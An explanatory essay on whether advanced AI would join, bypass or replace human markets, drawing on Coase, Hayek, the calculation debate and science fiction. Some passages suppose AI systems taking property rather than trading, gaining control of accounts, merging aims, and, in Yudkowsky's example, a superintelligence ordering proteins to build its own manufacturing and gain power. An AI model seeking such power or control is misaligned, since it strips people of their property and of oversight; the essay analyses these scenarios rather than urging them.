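# Would advanced AI systems take part in human markets, and what would an economy run by AI look like?

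## Markets, economic roles and the kinds of AI in question

Most forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy place AI systems inside the existing one. The systems take over some tasks, companies pay for their services, wages rise in some trades and fall in others, and money moves through the same banks, shops and labour markets as before. These forecasts rest on the assumption, seldom stated, that very capable systems would work, trade and earn in markets that people made for one another. The assumption may be a good one, and it fits the AI products now on sale well enough. But it combines several claims about what markets are for, what AI systems will be able to do and who will own what, and people who argue about "AI in the economy" are often arguing about different claims.

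### Markets, prices and firms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) defines markets as institutions in which individuals or collective agents exchange goods and services, usually with money as the medium, so that prices form. Collective agents include companies and governments, so a trader need not be a human being. Because the exchange is voluntary, it normally happens only when both sides expect to gain. Suppose a bookshop would pay up to $10 to have a parcel taken across town, and a courier would take it for anything above $6. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain is $4. At $7, the bookshop gains $3 and the courier $1.

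The bargain can still fail. The bookshop and the courier have to find each other, agree terms, check that the parcel arrived and have some remedy if it did not. Economists call the cost of doing this the transaction cost, and if it is $5 on a deal worth $4, the two won't trade. The bargain also needs property rights. A property right is a claim to use a thing, keep others from using it and sell it, which somebody will enforce. It is often just an entry in a land register or a bank's ledger, enforced by courts and police. The bookshop and the courier can trade peaceably in part because a third party, stronger than either, would step in if one of them took the other's money. Economists usually assume in their models that this third party exists, which is reasonable while all the traders are people and companies under a working government.

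Prices also carry information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) observed that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy runs on. One shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come free. His main example is tin. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price goes up. Users of tin economise, makers of substitutes find more buyers, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes of those substitutes, while hardly anyone involved knows the original cause. A tin user needs to know only how much harder tin has become to get relative to the other things he could use.

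*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) points out that a workman moves from one department of a firm to another because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase defines a firm as the set of relationships that arises when an entrepreneur, rather than the price mechanism, directs resources. The employee agrees to obey directions within certain limits in return for a certain payment, and this one contract replaces the many separate bargains he and his colleagues would otherwise have to strike. An economy of firms therefore relies on command within firms and prices outside them, and Coase explains the boundary between the two by the cost of using the market.

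Most of these arrangements developed to suit human abilities. Shops keep prices fixed long enough for people to read them, lawyers write contracts in sentences, and a court may take months to settle a dispute. A human-scale market is one whose speed, contracts, prices and goods suit human buyers, sellers and courts. Some existing markets are not human-scale. In high-frequency share trading, algorithms respond to market signals in fractions of a second, too fast for any person to follow, and a common explanation of the 2010 "flash crash" is that such algorithms set off a sudden market collapse among themselves (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Virtual Agent Economies*). Yet the shares still belonged to people and institutions. Anyone who claims that AI systems would "leave human markets" therefore has to specify whether the systems would stop trading at human speed or stop serving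 human owners.

### Six roles for an AI system

Whether an AI system takes part in a market depends on its role there. Suppose Ruth owns a courier business that takes in $1 million a year. She pays her drivers $500,000, spends $250,000 on vans and fuel, and pays $50,000 for an AI system that plans the routes, quotes prices to customers and decides when to call in extra drivers. She keeps the remaining $200,000.

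On the simplest reading, the system is a tool. Ruth pays its developer to use it, just as she pays a garage to use a van. She and the developer are the traders, and the system takes part in the market only as the van does, as something people buy and rent.

The system could also be a worker for hire. Suppose the developer offers it by the hour, rival couriers bid for it, and an hour costs more in December. The system now does a human dispatcher's job and competes with human dispatchers, so it belongs in any account of the labour market. But the $50,000 still goes to the developer, whereas a human dispatcher keeps the wage and can resign. Coase remarks in a footnote that a labour contract with no limits on the employer's powers would amount to voluntary slavery. The system has no labour contract at all, since the only agreement is between Ruth and the developer. An economist predicting dispatchers'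 wages can ignore this, but it is the main point for anyone asking what happens to the money that AI earns.

When the system haggles, it acts as an agent for a principal, the person or organisation it represents. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, imagine two personal assistants, each trying to book the same holiday accommodation on the same date for its own user. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can then spend on something that matters more to its user. Ruth's system might bargain over diesel with a fuel supplier's system in much the same way. Unlike a van, it would set terms and close deals, but Ruth would still bear the loss from a bad bargain.

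If Ruth gives the system more authority, it takes over the direction of the firm. It decides how many vans to run, which drivers to keep and whether to open a second depot. Ruth moves abroad and looks at the accounts once a year, but the $200,000 is still hers. In Coase's terms, the system now does the entrepreneur's work. Customers and suppliers deal with the business as they would with any other, and many might not notice the change.

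That changes only if the system comes to own property. Either the law would have to let it hold title to the vans and the bank balance, or it would need practical control of them, such as sole control of the keys to an account. It would then trade for itself, and could reinvest the $200,000, lend it or buy out a competitor without asking anybody. Machines can pay each other without owning anything. In another scenario in *Virtual Agent Economies*, one robot pays a second robot for the time and energy of doing a nearby job, and the second pays a software agent for advice on whether the offer is fair. All of that money may belong to the companies that deployed the machines.

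Finally, the system could be a consumer, buying things it wants for their own sake, which economists call final consumption. If it ran a delivery business, buying a second depot would not count, because the depot is a means to more deliveries. Buying computing time to work on a question in number theory that no customer will ever pay for might count, if answering the question were one of the system's own aims. An economy with such consumers could in principle go on producing without human customers, a possibility that has its own literature.

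The same program, with the same abilities, could fill any of the six roles. Contracts, law and practical control determine which one it has, and capability matters much less than people tend to assume. For example, a simple trading script with its own wallet could be an owner in all but law, while a far more capable system remains someone's tool. More capable systems may gain practical control of assets more easily, which is one reason arguments about roles and arguments about capability often overlap.

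### Today's agents, AGI and superintelligence

An AI agent, in current usage, is a program that takes a goal and pursues it over many steps by operating other software. It may search the web, write and run code, send messages or place orders. Companies already pay for agents of this kind.

The most detailed recent figures on what AI agents can do, as of late November 2026, come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Models are weaker at judgment. When the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable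 Tasks* (2026). Reliability is also a weak point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. These findings may soon be out of date. METR also concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models, although Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

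Those figures are for AI research, and running a courier business would pose different difficulties. Still, by that measure present agents are well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary widely, but the useful one for economic purposes is AI that can do any work an able adult can do, including running a company or operating robots. A system that writes excellent software but cannot manage a warehouse when things go wrong would not qualify.

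Unlike a human worker, an AGI could be copied. Once a single system can do a dispatcher's job, the number of such dispatchers depends on compute, the chips and power that AI runs on, rather than on how many people grow up and train for the work. Copying also makes it hard to say how many traders there are. A thousand copies of one system, each running a different courier business, might compete like a thousand rivals or act like branches of one company.

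Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers both a system somewhat better than any living engineer or negotiator and one whose plans nobody could follow. Some arguments also assume a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control of the whole world. In that case there are no independent traders, so there is no market in the ordinary sense.

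The evidence and arguments concern different kinds of AI. Experiments in which AI systems haggle or run a shop give evidence about today's agents. Models of wages and growth mostly concern AGI, because they describe an economy in which machines can replace a worker in any job. Two other claims mainly assume superintelligence. The claim that AI systems would coordinate without markets assumes they could plan better than a market allocates, and the claim that they would seize what they could have bought assumes that no court could hold them to their word. The argument from comparative advantage is supposed to hold for both AGI and superintelligence. It says that people would always have something worth selling, because trade depends on relative rather than absolute skill.

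Evidence about one of these kinds of AI is a poor guide to the others. We can learn very little about how a superintelligence would bargain from an agent that overpays a supplier in 2026. Likewise, proof that a superintelligence would have no use for human shops would be almost no help to a dispatcher who wants to know what she will earn in five years.

### Four separate questions

The assumption that AI will take part in human markets involves four yes-or-no questions, which can have different answers.

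AI systems might trade compute, data and services with one another at prices, or they might share plans and follow instructions, as the departments of a firm do. Any markets they used would not have to be human-scale. Tomašev and colleagues describe AI agents' markets by their permeability, the extent to which events in the agents' economy and in the human economy affect each other. They write that a fully permeable agent economy that nobody designed is in practice the same as AI agents taking part in the existing economy. Most forecasts start from that picture, but they allow that some separation could emerge unintentionally, for instance if people and AI systems found it difficult to do business with each other. They consider a completely sealed agent economy useless, which makes sense if people set up the economy for their own benefit but is less convincing if the AI systems have purposes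 of their own.

Even if AI systems traded actively with one another, they would not necessarily gain from trading with people. People trade with one another but buy nothing from the birds whose trees they cut down. AI systems would gain from trading with people only if people could offer something that would cost more to get another way, even after including the transaction costs of dealing with slow and forgetful partners.

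AI systems might take goods instead of trading for them, since a party that can gain from a trade can sometimes gain more by taking. Among people, enforcement of property rights usually makes taking the worse choice. Whether enforcement could also deter AI systems depends on how powerful the systems are, what their aims are, and who controls them.

If an AI system is a tool or a faithful agent, all three questions are about its owner or principal. Ruth decides whether to trade with her neighbours or rob them, and the software carries out her decision. The questions apply to the AI itself only to the extent that it has its own aims and some freedom to act on them.

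Even if AI systems used markets, found people worth trading with and respected their property, that would not determine how much people would earn for an hour of work, who would own the machines, or how much a person without shares or land could afford to buy. These questions arise in full even without superintelligence, if AI never becomes more than a tool, provided that the tool can do every job and somebody else owns it.

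## Household robots in older science fiction, and what the comparison shows

Long before anyone could buy a capable AI system, fiction writers had to decide what such machines would do to jobs, shops and money. Many of them replaced the servant with a robot and left the rest of society unchanged. Their stories look dated now, which is some evidence, though weaker than it first appears, that forecasts which add AI to today's economy will soon look dated too.

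### Six stories

The American cartoon series *The Jetsons*, first broadcast in 1962, is the clearest example. Jane Jetson gets a robot maid called Rosey, an old demonstration model, from a rental agency. Her husband George mostly pushes a button at a sprocket manufacturer. In the first episode his boss comes to dinner, fires him, tastes Rosey's cooking and gives him his job back with a raise. The robot does a human maid's work, but very little else has changed. George still earns a wage, Jane still does the shopping, and the agency is an ordinary business.

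Isaac Asimov's story "Robbie" (1940) is about a robot nursemaid owned by the Weston family. When Mrs Weston starts to worry about the neighbours, they send it back to the manufacturer and get their daughter a dog. In the version Asimov published in *I, Robot* (1950), Mr Weston remarks that the robot cost him half a year's income and is cleverer than half his office staff. Yet the office staff still have their jobs. Asimov seems to have noticed that this needed explaining, because a factory manager later says the unions would never let the company routinely use robots to build robots.

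In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door into Summer* (1957), the household robot is a commercial product, and much of the plot concerns who owns the company that makes it. The engineer Dan Davis invents Hired Girl, a floor-cleaning machine that looks more like a vacuum cleaner than a maid. It sells well enough that his partner and his fiancée cheat him out of the firm. After thirty years in suspended animation, he finds work crushing new cars for scrap, because government price supports have made it worthwhile to build cars that nobody will drive. Heinlein's future economy produces more cars than it can use, but people still earn wages and own shares.

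In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots produce so much that the government requires people to consume it. People still have jobs and buy goods, but poor families must get through a heavy quota of food, clothes and furniture, while the rich have the privilege of living simply and working more. The hero secretly has his household robots wear out his quota for him, and the authorities adopt the idea when they find out.

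Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) starts out like *The Jetsons*. Underhill sells household robots in a small town. Then a rival opens with better ones, the humanoids, and ruins his business almost at once. The humanoids' purpose is to serve people and guard them from harm. In return for their service, they have people sign over their property. They also forbid anything that might cause an injury, including driving and cooking. No customer owns the humanoids, since a central machine on another planet directs them all. By the end there is no work to do and nothing to buy, and the arrangement is very close to a singleton.

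In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a company manufactures artificial workers and sells them as cheap labour. Its manager promises that within ten years goods will cost almost nothing and nobody will have to work. Instead, workers riot against the robots, governments arm the robots and then use them as soldiers, and the robots eventually kill every human but one.

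Half of these stories break the pattern, and the oldest breaks it most completely. The What Works podcast episode *Disrupting Housework (Without Robots or Replicators)* also points to quieter speculative stories in which housework develops in a completely different direction from Rosey. The argument that older science fiction left society unchanged therefore applies only to *The Jetsons* and stories like it.

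### The argument from the stories

With that restriction, the argument runs as follows.

1. The writers changed one thing, by putting a machine in the servant's place, and kept the household, the job and the shop.
2. They were wrong about the form the change would take.
3. Forecasts in which superintelligence competes for jobs or sells its services also put a new machine in an old place and keep everything around it.
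4. Those forecasts are therefore probably wrong about the form of the change as well.

Mr Weston's office staff are the best evidence for this. A machine that could mind a child, follow a conversation and use its judgment could do many other jobs, and a writer can keep it in the nursery only by ignoring them. Karnofsky, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, finds a similar omission in everyday talk about AI and jobs. If AI replaced America's truck drivers, he argues, more than 3 million people would look for other work and find it. To leave them unemployed for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task anyone would pay for. He thinks AI that versatile would be close to AI that can do everything successful scientists and engineers do. The scientific AI might even arrive first, because research demands less dexterity and social skill. In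 that case, the robot maid would arrive after the robot scientist, in a world that was already very strange. Karnofsky offers this as an intuition and accepts that the two kinds of AI could arrive decades apart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reaches a more extreme conclusion in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), without imagining household robots. He writes that asking what a superintelligence would do to the labour market is like asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China. He suggests that people who worry about it taking janitors' jobs are picturing the difference between a professor and a janitor, when they should picture the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. He expects a superintelligence to seek the fastest route to power over the physical world and not to bother with money. In his example,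 it works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build ever smaller and better manufacturing machinery, after which it doesn't need customers.

Yudkowsky's example relies on markets more than he intends. Laboratories charge to make proteins to order, so the system's first step is a purchase, and it leaves the human economy only once it has something better. How long that takes depends on whether the manufacturing machinery is possible and how hard it is to build, and the Moon comparison doesn't address either question. He also limits the claim to superintelligence. If machines moved slowly through the human range of ability, he would defer to ordinary economic analysis, in which wages first rise and may later fall.

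### The same objection to economic models

Economists can make the same mistake as The Jetsons when they model advanced AI. A model of the economy reduces many facts to a few quantities and equations, and the hard part is deciding what to leave out. Economists typically take an existing model and change a parameter, such as the share of tasks that machines can do. They keep the model's assumptions that property is secure, that traders are distinct from one another, that people do the consuming, and that what people want can be taken as given. These assumptions were reasonable for the steam engine and the internet. AI that could copy itself, own things or change what people want might make any of them false, even though the mathematics would still be correct.

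The usual economic assumption that customers know what they want would be a poor starting point for modeling an economy of five-year-olds. Parents can change a five-year-old's preferences, often without any pressure, by pointing out a consequence or showing her something new. She also knows so little about the world that any adult could cheat her in a trade, which is partly why the law protects her. If AI systems understood adults as well as adults understand small children, the assumption would be just as poor for adults.

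A forecast becomes much less likely to be right as it relies on more doubtful assumptions. Suppose it needs ten, each with a 60% chance of holding. If they are independent and the failure of any one overturns the result, the forecast has a 0.6% chance of being right. At 90% each, it has a 35% chance. The chance can be much higher if either condition fails. Many results do not need all ten assumptions, and assumptions about AI tend to hold or fail together. For example, a government strong enough to protect people's property could probably also protect them from manipulation.

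The best reply to the whole criticism is that a forecast of faster growth, or of a smaller share of national income going to human workers, does not obviously fail if AI systems turn out to buy things for themselves or influence human tastes. Conventional models can also predict drastic change. Cunningham (2026) treats AGI as extra labour in a standard model, starting with the equivalent of 100 million human workers and doubling the number every year. After five years there would be 3.2 billion, nearly twenty times the present American labour force. Cunningham says the models "go bananas" without any change to their structure. An economist can therefore predict an upheaval with a conventional model, but cannot use it to tell whether the new workers would go on using markets.

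Some forecasts do look like *The Jetsons*, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14% chance to a scenario for 2030 in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Experts asked to assume that scenario forecast annual growth of around 4%, against 2.5% without it. They may be right about the first few years, because it takes time to build millions of robots and reorganise companies. But 4% would need much more justification as a forecast of such an economy's long-run growth.

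### What machines did to housework

The second premise, that the writers got the form of the change wrong, depends on history. People mechanized housework without building humanlike robots. A century ago, washing clothes by hand meant carrying and heating water, scrubbing and wringing. Pipes, gas and electricity replaced the carrying and heating, and the washing machine replaced the scrubbing by spinning clothes in a drum, a different method from washing by hand. Factories took on other household work by selling ready-made clothes and packaged food.

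The commentator Tim Worstall, quoted by Henderson (2017), cites an estimate that running a household took 60 hours of drudgery a week in 1930 and takes about 15 now. Worstall thinks the first figure is a little too high and the second a little too low, and he attributes the drop to automation. But the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that for decades the new appliances did not give housewives much free time, because standards of cleanliness rose and the machines also replaced work that servants, husbands and children used to do. Machines alone did not displace servants. As Yudkowsky points out, maids became rare because they were offered better jobs, and plenty of people would still hire one if they could afford to.

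Worstall calls the fall in women's household hours the biggest change in working time of the past century. The older stories missed its consequences for the household, and they also got the shape of the machine wrong. In *The Jetsons*, Jane has a robot maid and stays at home, though when the show was made, growing numbers of real women with much cruder machines were going out to work.

They were right that people would still have jobs and buy things from shops. More than sixty years after the first episode, most adults in rich countries have an employer and buy most of what they use. Washing machines fitted into this economy, since people bought them from retailers with their wages. So did nearly every other major technology since the railway. Manufacturers sold telephones and computers in existing markets, and the new markets that formed around them also had customers, prices and contracts.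 Technology has occasionally changed economic institutions more deeply. Spinning machines too big for a cottage, for example, moved spinners from their homes into factories to work for a wage, but that change brought more people into the labour market.

This is a serious problem for the argument from the stories, because the word "form" covers both the design of a machine and the institutions around it. The writers misjudged the design, but the conclusion about superintelligence concerns the institutions, which *The Jetsons* forecast rather well. A defender can answer, and may well be right, that superintelligence differs from a washing machine because it could own things, make plans and run the shop. But the conclusion then rests entirely on that difference, and the old stories add no support for it.

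### Home robots now on sale

Mechanical servants may also still arrive, but later than expected. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a general-purpose robot would benefit from roughly human size, shape and strength because it would have to move through and reach into spaces designed for people. He expected the first such machines between 2000 and 2010. But in *Rosie the Robot Won't Be Cleaning Your House Anytime Soon*, Vanian (2016) could point only to vacuum cleaners as household robots that worked on their own.

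Humanoid robots for the home have since gone on sale. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* describes tests of Neo Gamma, a humanoid in a soft knitted covering, which 1X Technologies designed to help with chores. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo Gamma's successor, NEO, at $20,000 outright or $499 a month. That monthly fee would pay a human cleaner $25 an hour for about 20 hours.

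NEO was much less impressive without human help. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one before the launch, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operated it remotely, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to offer buyers the same kind of remote help with chores the robot had not yet learned. To that extent the customer is hiring a remote worker, which changes the labour market but is hardly automation. The software has had a year to improve since then, and a fair test now would be how many hours of chores such a robot completes in an ordinary home with no operator.

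The economist Robin Hanson proposes a stricter test in an older blog post, *I Was Wrong*. He asks when more than half of American households will use robots for more than half of the house cleaning that people do today, weighted by the time saved. He guessed that this would take at least two decades. By that test, a $20,000 robot with a human operator counts for very little, and a robot vacuum counts only for the time it saves.

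Other forecasts depend on what counts as a robot. Slashdot's *Almost 40% of Domestic Tasks Could Be Done By Robots 'Within Decade'* reports a 2023 survey in which 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan expected robots to be able to do about 39% of domestic tasks within ten years. They thought grocery shopping would be the easiest to automate and caring for children and old people the hardest. But a household can already automate most of its grocery shopping by ordering online for delivery, without a robot to carry a basket. *When we have droids* (2026), a personal blog post, predicts the uses of home robots by asking what rich people get from full-time help, and pictures a robot going to the market every day for fresh food. This is a sensible way to guess what people will buy first, but it again gives the robot a servant's role and assumes there will still be a market to visit.

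*What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?* starts instead from work that nobody does now because it costs too much, which takes it beyond a servant's traditional duties. But it is still about what people would have robots do for them, and it leaves open whether the robots' dealings with one another would resemble a market.

### Economics 2.0

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) does imagine such dealings. Its early chapters are set in a recognisable economy, where the hero, Manfred Macx, gives away business ideas and lives on the gratitude of people who profit from them. He designs a system of central planning, run by interlocking companies with no staff, that could trade smoothly with outside markets. Later, self-aware corporations displace humans from the top of the economy. By the eighth decade of the century, capitalism has collapsed, and Economics 2.0, a set of superior allocation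 algorithms, has replaced it.

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* reproduces passages in which newcomers to a human settlement on Saturn learn that food, housing and basic clothing are free, though money still exists for other goods. Their society is richer than any in history but a poor backwater compared with its neighbours. They can join the richer economy only through "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The welcome notes also warn against signing financial contracts with anyone who runs Economics 2.0, listing this alongside giving bank details to the son of the Nigerian Minister of Finance.

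*Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021), a literary study of the novel, highlights what the surgery does to people. Some people first tried to keep up by uploading and copying their minds, but the copies still had human limits. Manfred's grandson explains that adding the extensions needed for Economics 2.0 replaces a person's continuous consciousness with a log of bids and requests between agents. The result is very efficient but is no longer a conscious human being in any recognisable sense.

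If agents in Stross's Economics 2.0 still make bids, and outsiders can still sign contracts with them, it sounds more like a market too fast and complicated for people than like the end of markets. But Stross also calls it a set of deterministic allocation algorithms, which sounds like planning. The novel doesn't settle which it is, and doesn't need to, since either version shuts people out. The difference matters for a forecast because people might still own shares in a market they were too slow to trade in, as they do with high-frequency trading today, while a planned system might have no shares to own.

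A story like this can expose an assumption by describing a world where it fails. *Accelerando* makes it harder to assume that a richer economy would have room for everybody who wanted to join. A story can also show that several developments fit together, although a skilled writer can hide the places where they don't, as Asimov nearly did with the office staff. Readers can't judge from a story how likely these developments are, and each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen as told. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus makes a similar complaint about a well-known forecast written as a story, which he finds very effective as fiction but "crafted to look like science".

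Writers who work out the physics of a spacecraft with great care often give little thought to who would pay for it. Economists tend to have the opposite weakness. When they look decades ahead, they usually leave out particular technologies and assume that the economy will keep working much as it does now. Novelists also need characters readers can follow, so they tend to favour futures in which people still matter, or at least survive to describe what happened. Stross gives his human characters a refuge on Saturn, and readers learn about Economics 2.0 largely from people who cannot take part in it and do not understand it.

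## Whether AI systems would coordinate by market or by command

Stross leaves open whether Economics 2.0 is a market or a planned economy. Economists have argued for a century about when each works better, and one argument drawn from that debate is that advanced AI systems would need markets much less than people do.

1. Markets are useful because the traders are separate from one another, know different things and want different things.
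2. Advanced AI systems could be copied, share goals and pass knowledge to one another directly.
3. They would therefore differ less in what they know and want than people do.
4. So they would have less need of prices, and would do more by shared plan or instruction.

The conclusion is only comparative. AI systems could need prices less than people do and still use them a great deal. The argument also covers only dealings among AI systems, not the burden of dealing with slower humans.

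### Where a firm stops growing

Coase explains why one enormous firm doesn't do everything, even though firms save the cost of using the market. A firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as making it on the open market or leaving it to another firm. Suppose each van repair costs Ruth $60 on top of the work itself, because she has to call garages, haggle and check the bill. Supervising her own mechanic would cost $50 a repair, so she hires one. Then she adds a paint shop and a fuel depot, which leave her less attention for each job, and the cost of supervising each further job rises above $60, so she goes back to buying from other firms.

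Coase gives several reasons why the cost of organising transactions inside a firm rises as the firm grows. Each extra transaction may be harder to organise than the last, and an overstretched entrepreneur uses resources less well. Large firms may also have to pay more for some inputs, for instance because able people would rather run a small business than a department. A manager that could be copied would weaken all of these limits. Every department could have its own full-time manager, and the copies would not want independence unless somebody had designed them to. On Coase's reasoning, then, AI could make very large firms workable.

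But AI would also make markets cheaper to use, so cheaper coordination does not by itself favour either markets or firms. Coase observes in a note that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside the firm, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the first by more than the second. If software cut Ruth's cost of buying a repair from $60 to $6 and her cost of supervising one from $50 to $10, she would close the workshop, but she would keep it if supervision fell to $3.

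Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to help firms more than markets. In Goldfarb's summary of their model, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, local "entrepreneurs" know things that headquarters does not. Once AI can write that knowledge down and process it, headquarters has less reason to leave decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they consider the early evidence largely consistent with this. They accept that some conditions would still favour decentralisation.

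An economy of larger firms is still very different from one run by a single planner. Coase thought a competitive system had an "optimum" amount of planning, because firms arise voluntarily where they can coordinate production more cheaply than the market. A firm that grows too big loses business to smaller ones. A planner with no competitors would not lose business this way, however badly it planned.

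### What a planner would have to know

Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate in 1920 by arguing that a planned economy could not price its capital goods. If the state owned every furnace and lathe, nobody would buy or sell them, and planners could not compare the costs of different production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus.

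*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) sets out the mathematics that later made planning look more practical. In Wassily Leontief's input–output method, the planner needs to know what people want and what each product takes to make. If *d* is the list of final demands, *A* the table of inputs per unit of output and *x* the total to produce, then *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Suppose people want 80 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal. Making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and producing a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel. The mills must then produce 100 tonnes of steel, including 20 for the mines, and the mines must produce 100 tonnes of coal, including 50 for the mills.

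A computer can solve the same equations for a very large number of products. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, reports that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an issue. This slightly understates the problem, because many real decisions are all-or-nothing. There are about a billion billion ways to decide which of 60 possible factories to open, and each further factory doubles the number. A computer a thousand times faster could check every combination for only about ten more factories. Planners can often find a good answer without checking them all, but *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) is right that an optimum is irrelevant in practice if finding it takes exponential time or astronomical amounts of communication. A market would face the same difficulty, and it does not find the optimum either.

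Fernández Salguero also directly compares a simulated planner with a simulated market in invented economies of 150 sectors. The planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31 on a score where lower is better. But the planner had the table of inputs, and the market's firms did not use it. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firm assigned to them, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these faults and does not claim to have shown that planning is better. The simulation mostly shows that a planner who already has the right table can use it well.

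Hayek had argued that no central planner could have all the information needed to plan an economy. A central office works from statistics, which group together items that differ in location and quality, even though those differences may determine what someone should do. Much of the relevant knowledge is also new, because economic problems arise from change. Hayek concluded that many decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

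More computing power weakens this objection without removing it. If AI systems already run the depots, their records contain much of what a dispatcher used to keep in her head, and a central system could read them. But the AI systems also produce far more information for a planner to absorb. If a planner has a tenth of the world's compute and the systems it directs have the rest, it cannot check all their reasoning by repeating it. It has to rely on summaries, which leave out details, as Hayek complained that statistics do. Extra compute also doesn't reveal what people want before they have had a chance to choose, or make a manager report honestly when a false report would get him more steel.

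Hayek also conceded to the other side that even one mind with all the data would need numerical indices of how scarce each resource was, since otherwise it would have to rework the entire plan after every small change. This applies directly to a singleton. Suppose a single system has 100 hours of chip time. One project is worth 5 points an hour for up to 60 hours, and another is worth 3 points an hour for up to 80. The best plan gives 60 hours to the first and 40 to the second, so an extra hour is worth 3 points. The system can then accept a small new project worth 4 points an hour, or reject one worth 2, without reworking the plan.

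The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich derived numbers of this kind from planning problems, and economists now call them shadow prices. They do most of what Hayek wanted prices to do, without anyone owning the chips, bidding or getting paid. Saying that AI systems would still need prices is therefore a much weaker claim than saying they would still need markets, and people often defend the claim about markets with arguments that show only a need for prices.

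### Copies, distance and local knowledge

AI systems can already share knowledge directly to some extent. In federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues at Google described in 2017, many phones each train a copy of the same model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. Every phone then gets a model that has learned from all the others, without any payment. People cannot transfer what they have learned this way, so a retiring engineer cannot simply send forty years of experience to her successors.

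Copying an AI system works well for sharing general skill and badly for sharing short-lived facts. Imagine 1,000 copies of a dispatch system, each running a different depot. They are identical at nine in the morning, but by noon the Denver copy has recorded that a bridge is closed, and the Boston copy has recorded that a customer has moved. If each copy writes 10,000 words of notes a day, reading everyone's notes would mean ten million words a day for each copy and ten billion for all of them together. Most of this reading would be wasted, since a closed bridge in Denver doesn't matter to the Boston depot. It makes more sense for each copy to keep its own notes and send the others a short message about what they can use, such as how urgently its depot needs another van, which is similar to a price.

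Distance adds to the problem. Light takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back, and an ordinary three-gigahertz processor runs 400 million cycles in that time. A message to Mars takes between three and 22 minutes each way. These delays matter more the faster the machines think, so a copy will often have to act without waiting for an answer.

All this is a good argument for letting copies decide things locally, but they could do so without a market. A ship's captain out of contact with the admiralty follows standing orders and uses his judgment about what the admiral would want. Copies with the same goal could do this much better than people, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do with the same information. Prices are convenient for such systems when copies know different things, but owners, payment and profit become necessary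 only when their aims differ as well.

### Rival principals and the counting of traders

AI systems would probably have different aims, at least while they work for people. If Ruth and her main competitor use the same dispatch program, the two copies may be identical, yet they compete for the bookshop's business. Even copies given the same goal, such as "Maximise the profit of the firm you work for", can have conflicting aims if they work for different firms.

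Shared aims are attractive because conflicting ones cause measurable losses. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. If a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, and either might value the item more, no voluntary way of bargaining can secure every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidises it. Each side gains by misstating its valuation, and sometimes the misstatements are large enough that the deal fails. In the standard textbook case, the bookshop's value for a delivery and the courier's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. Even under the best possible rules, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $2.50, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains. Two copies of an AI system with a single goal would tell each other the true figures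 and lose none of those gains.

Systems with different aims might try to get this benefit by merging. If one system controlled 60% of some resource and another controlled 40%, they could jointly build a successor that pursued both aims in roughly those proportions, and they would have nothing left to bargain over afterwards. But they would have to bargain over the proportions first, and each would need to verify that the other had handed over what it promised. An AI agent for a courier firm would also need the owner's permission to merge the firm's interests with a competitor's. Merger is therefore much easier to imagine for systems that own themselves than for systems with rival principals.

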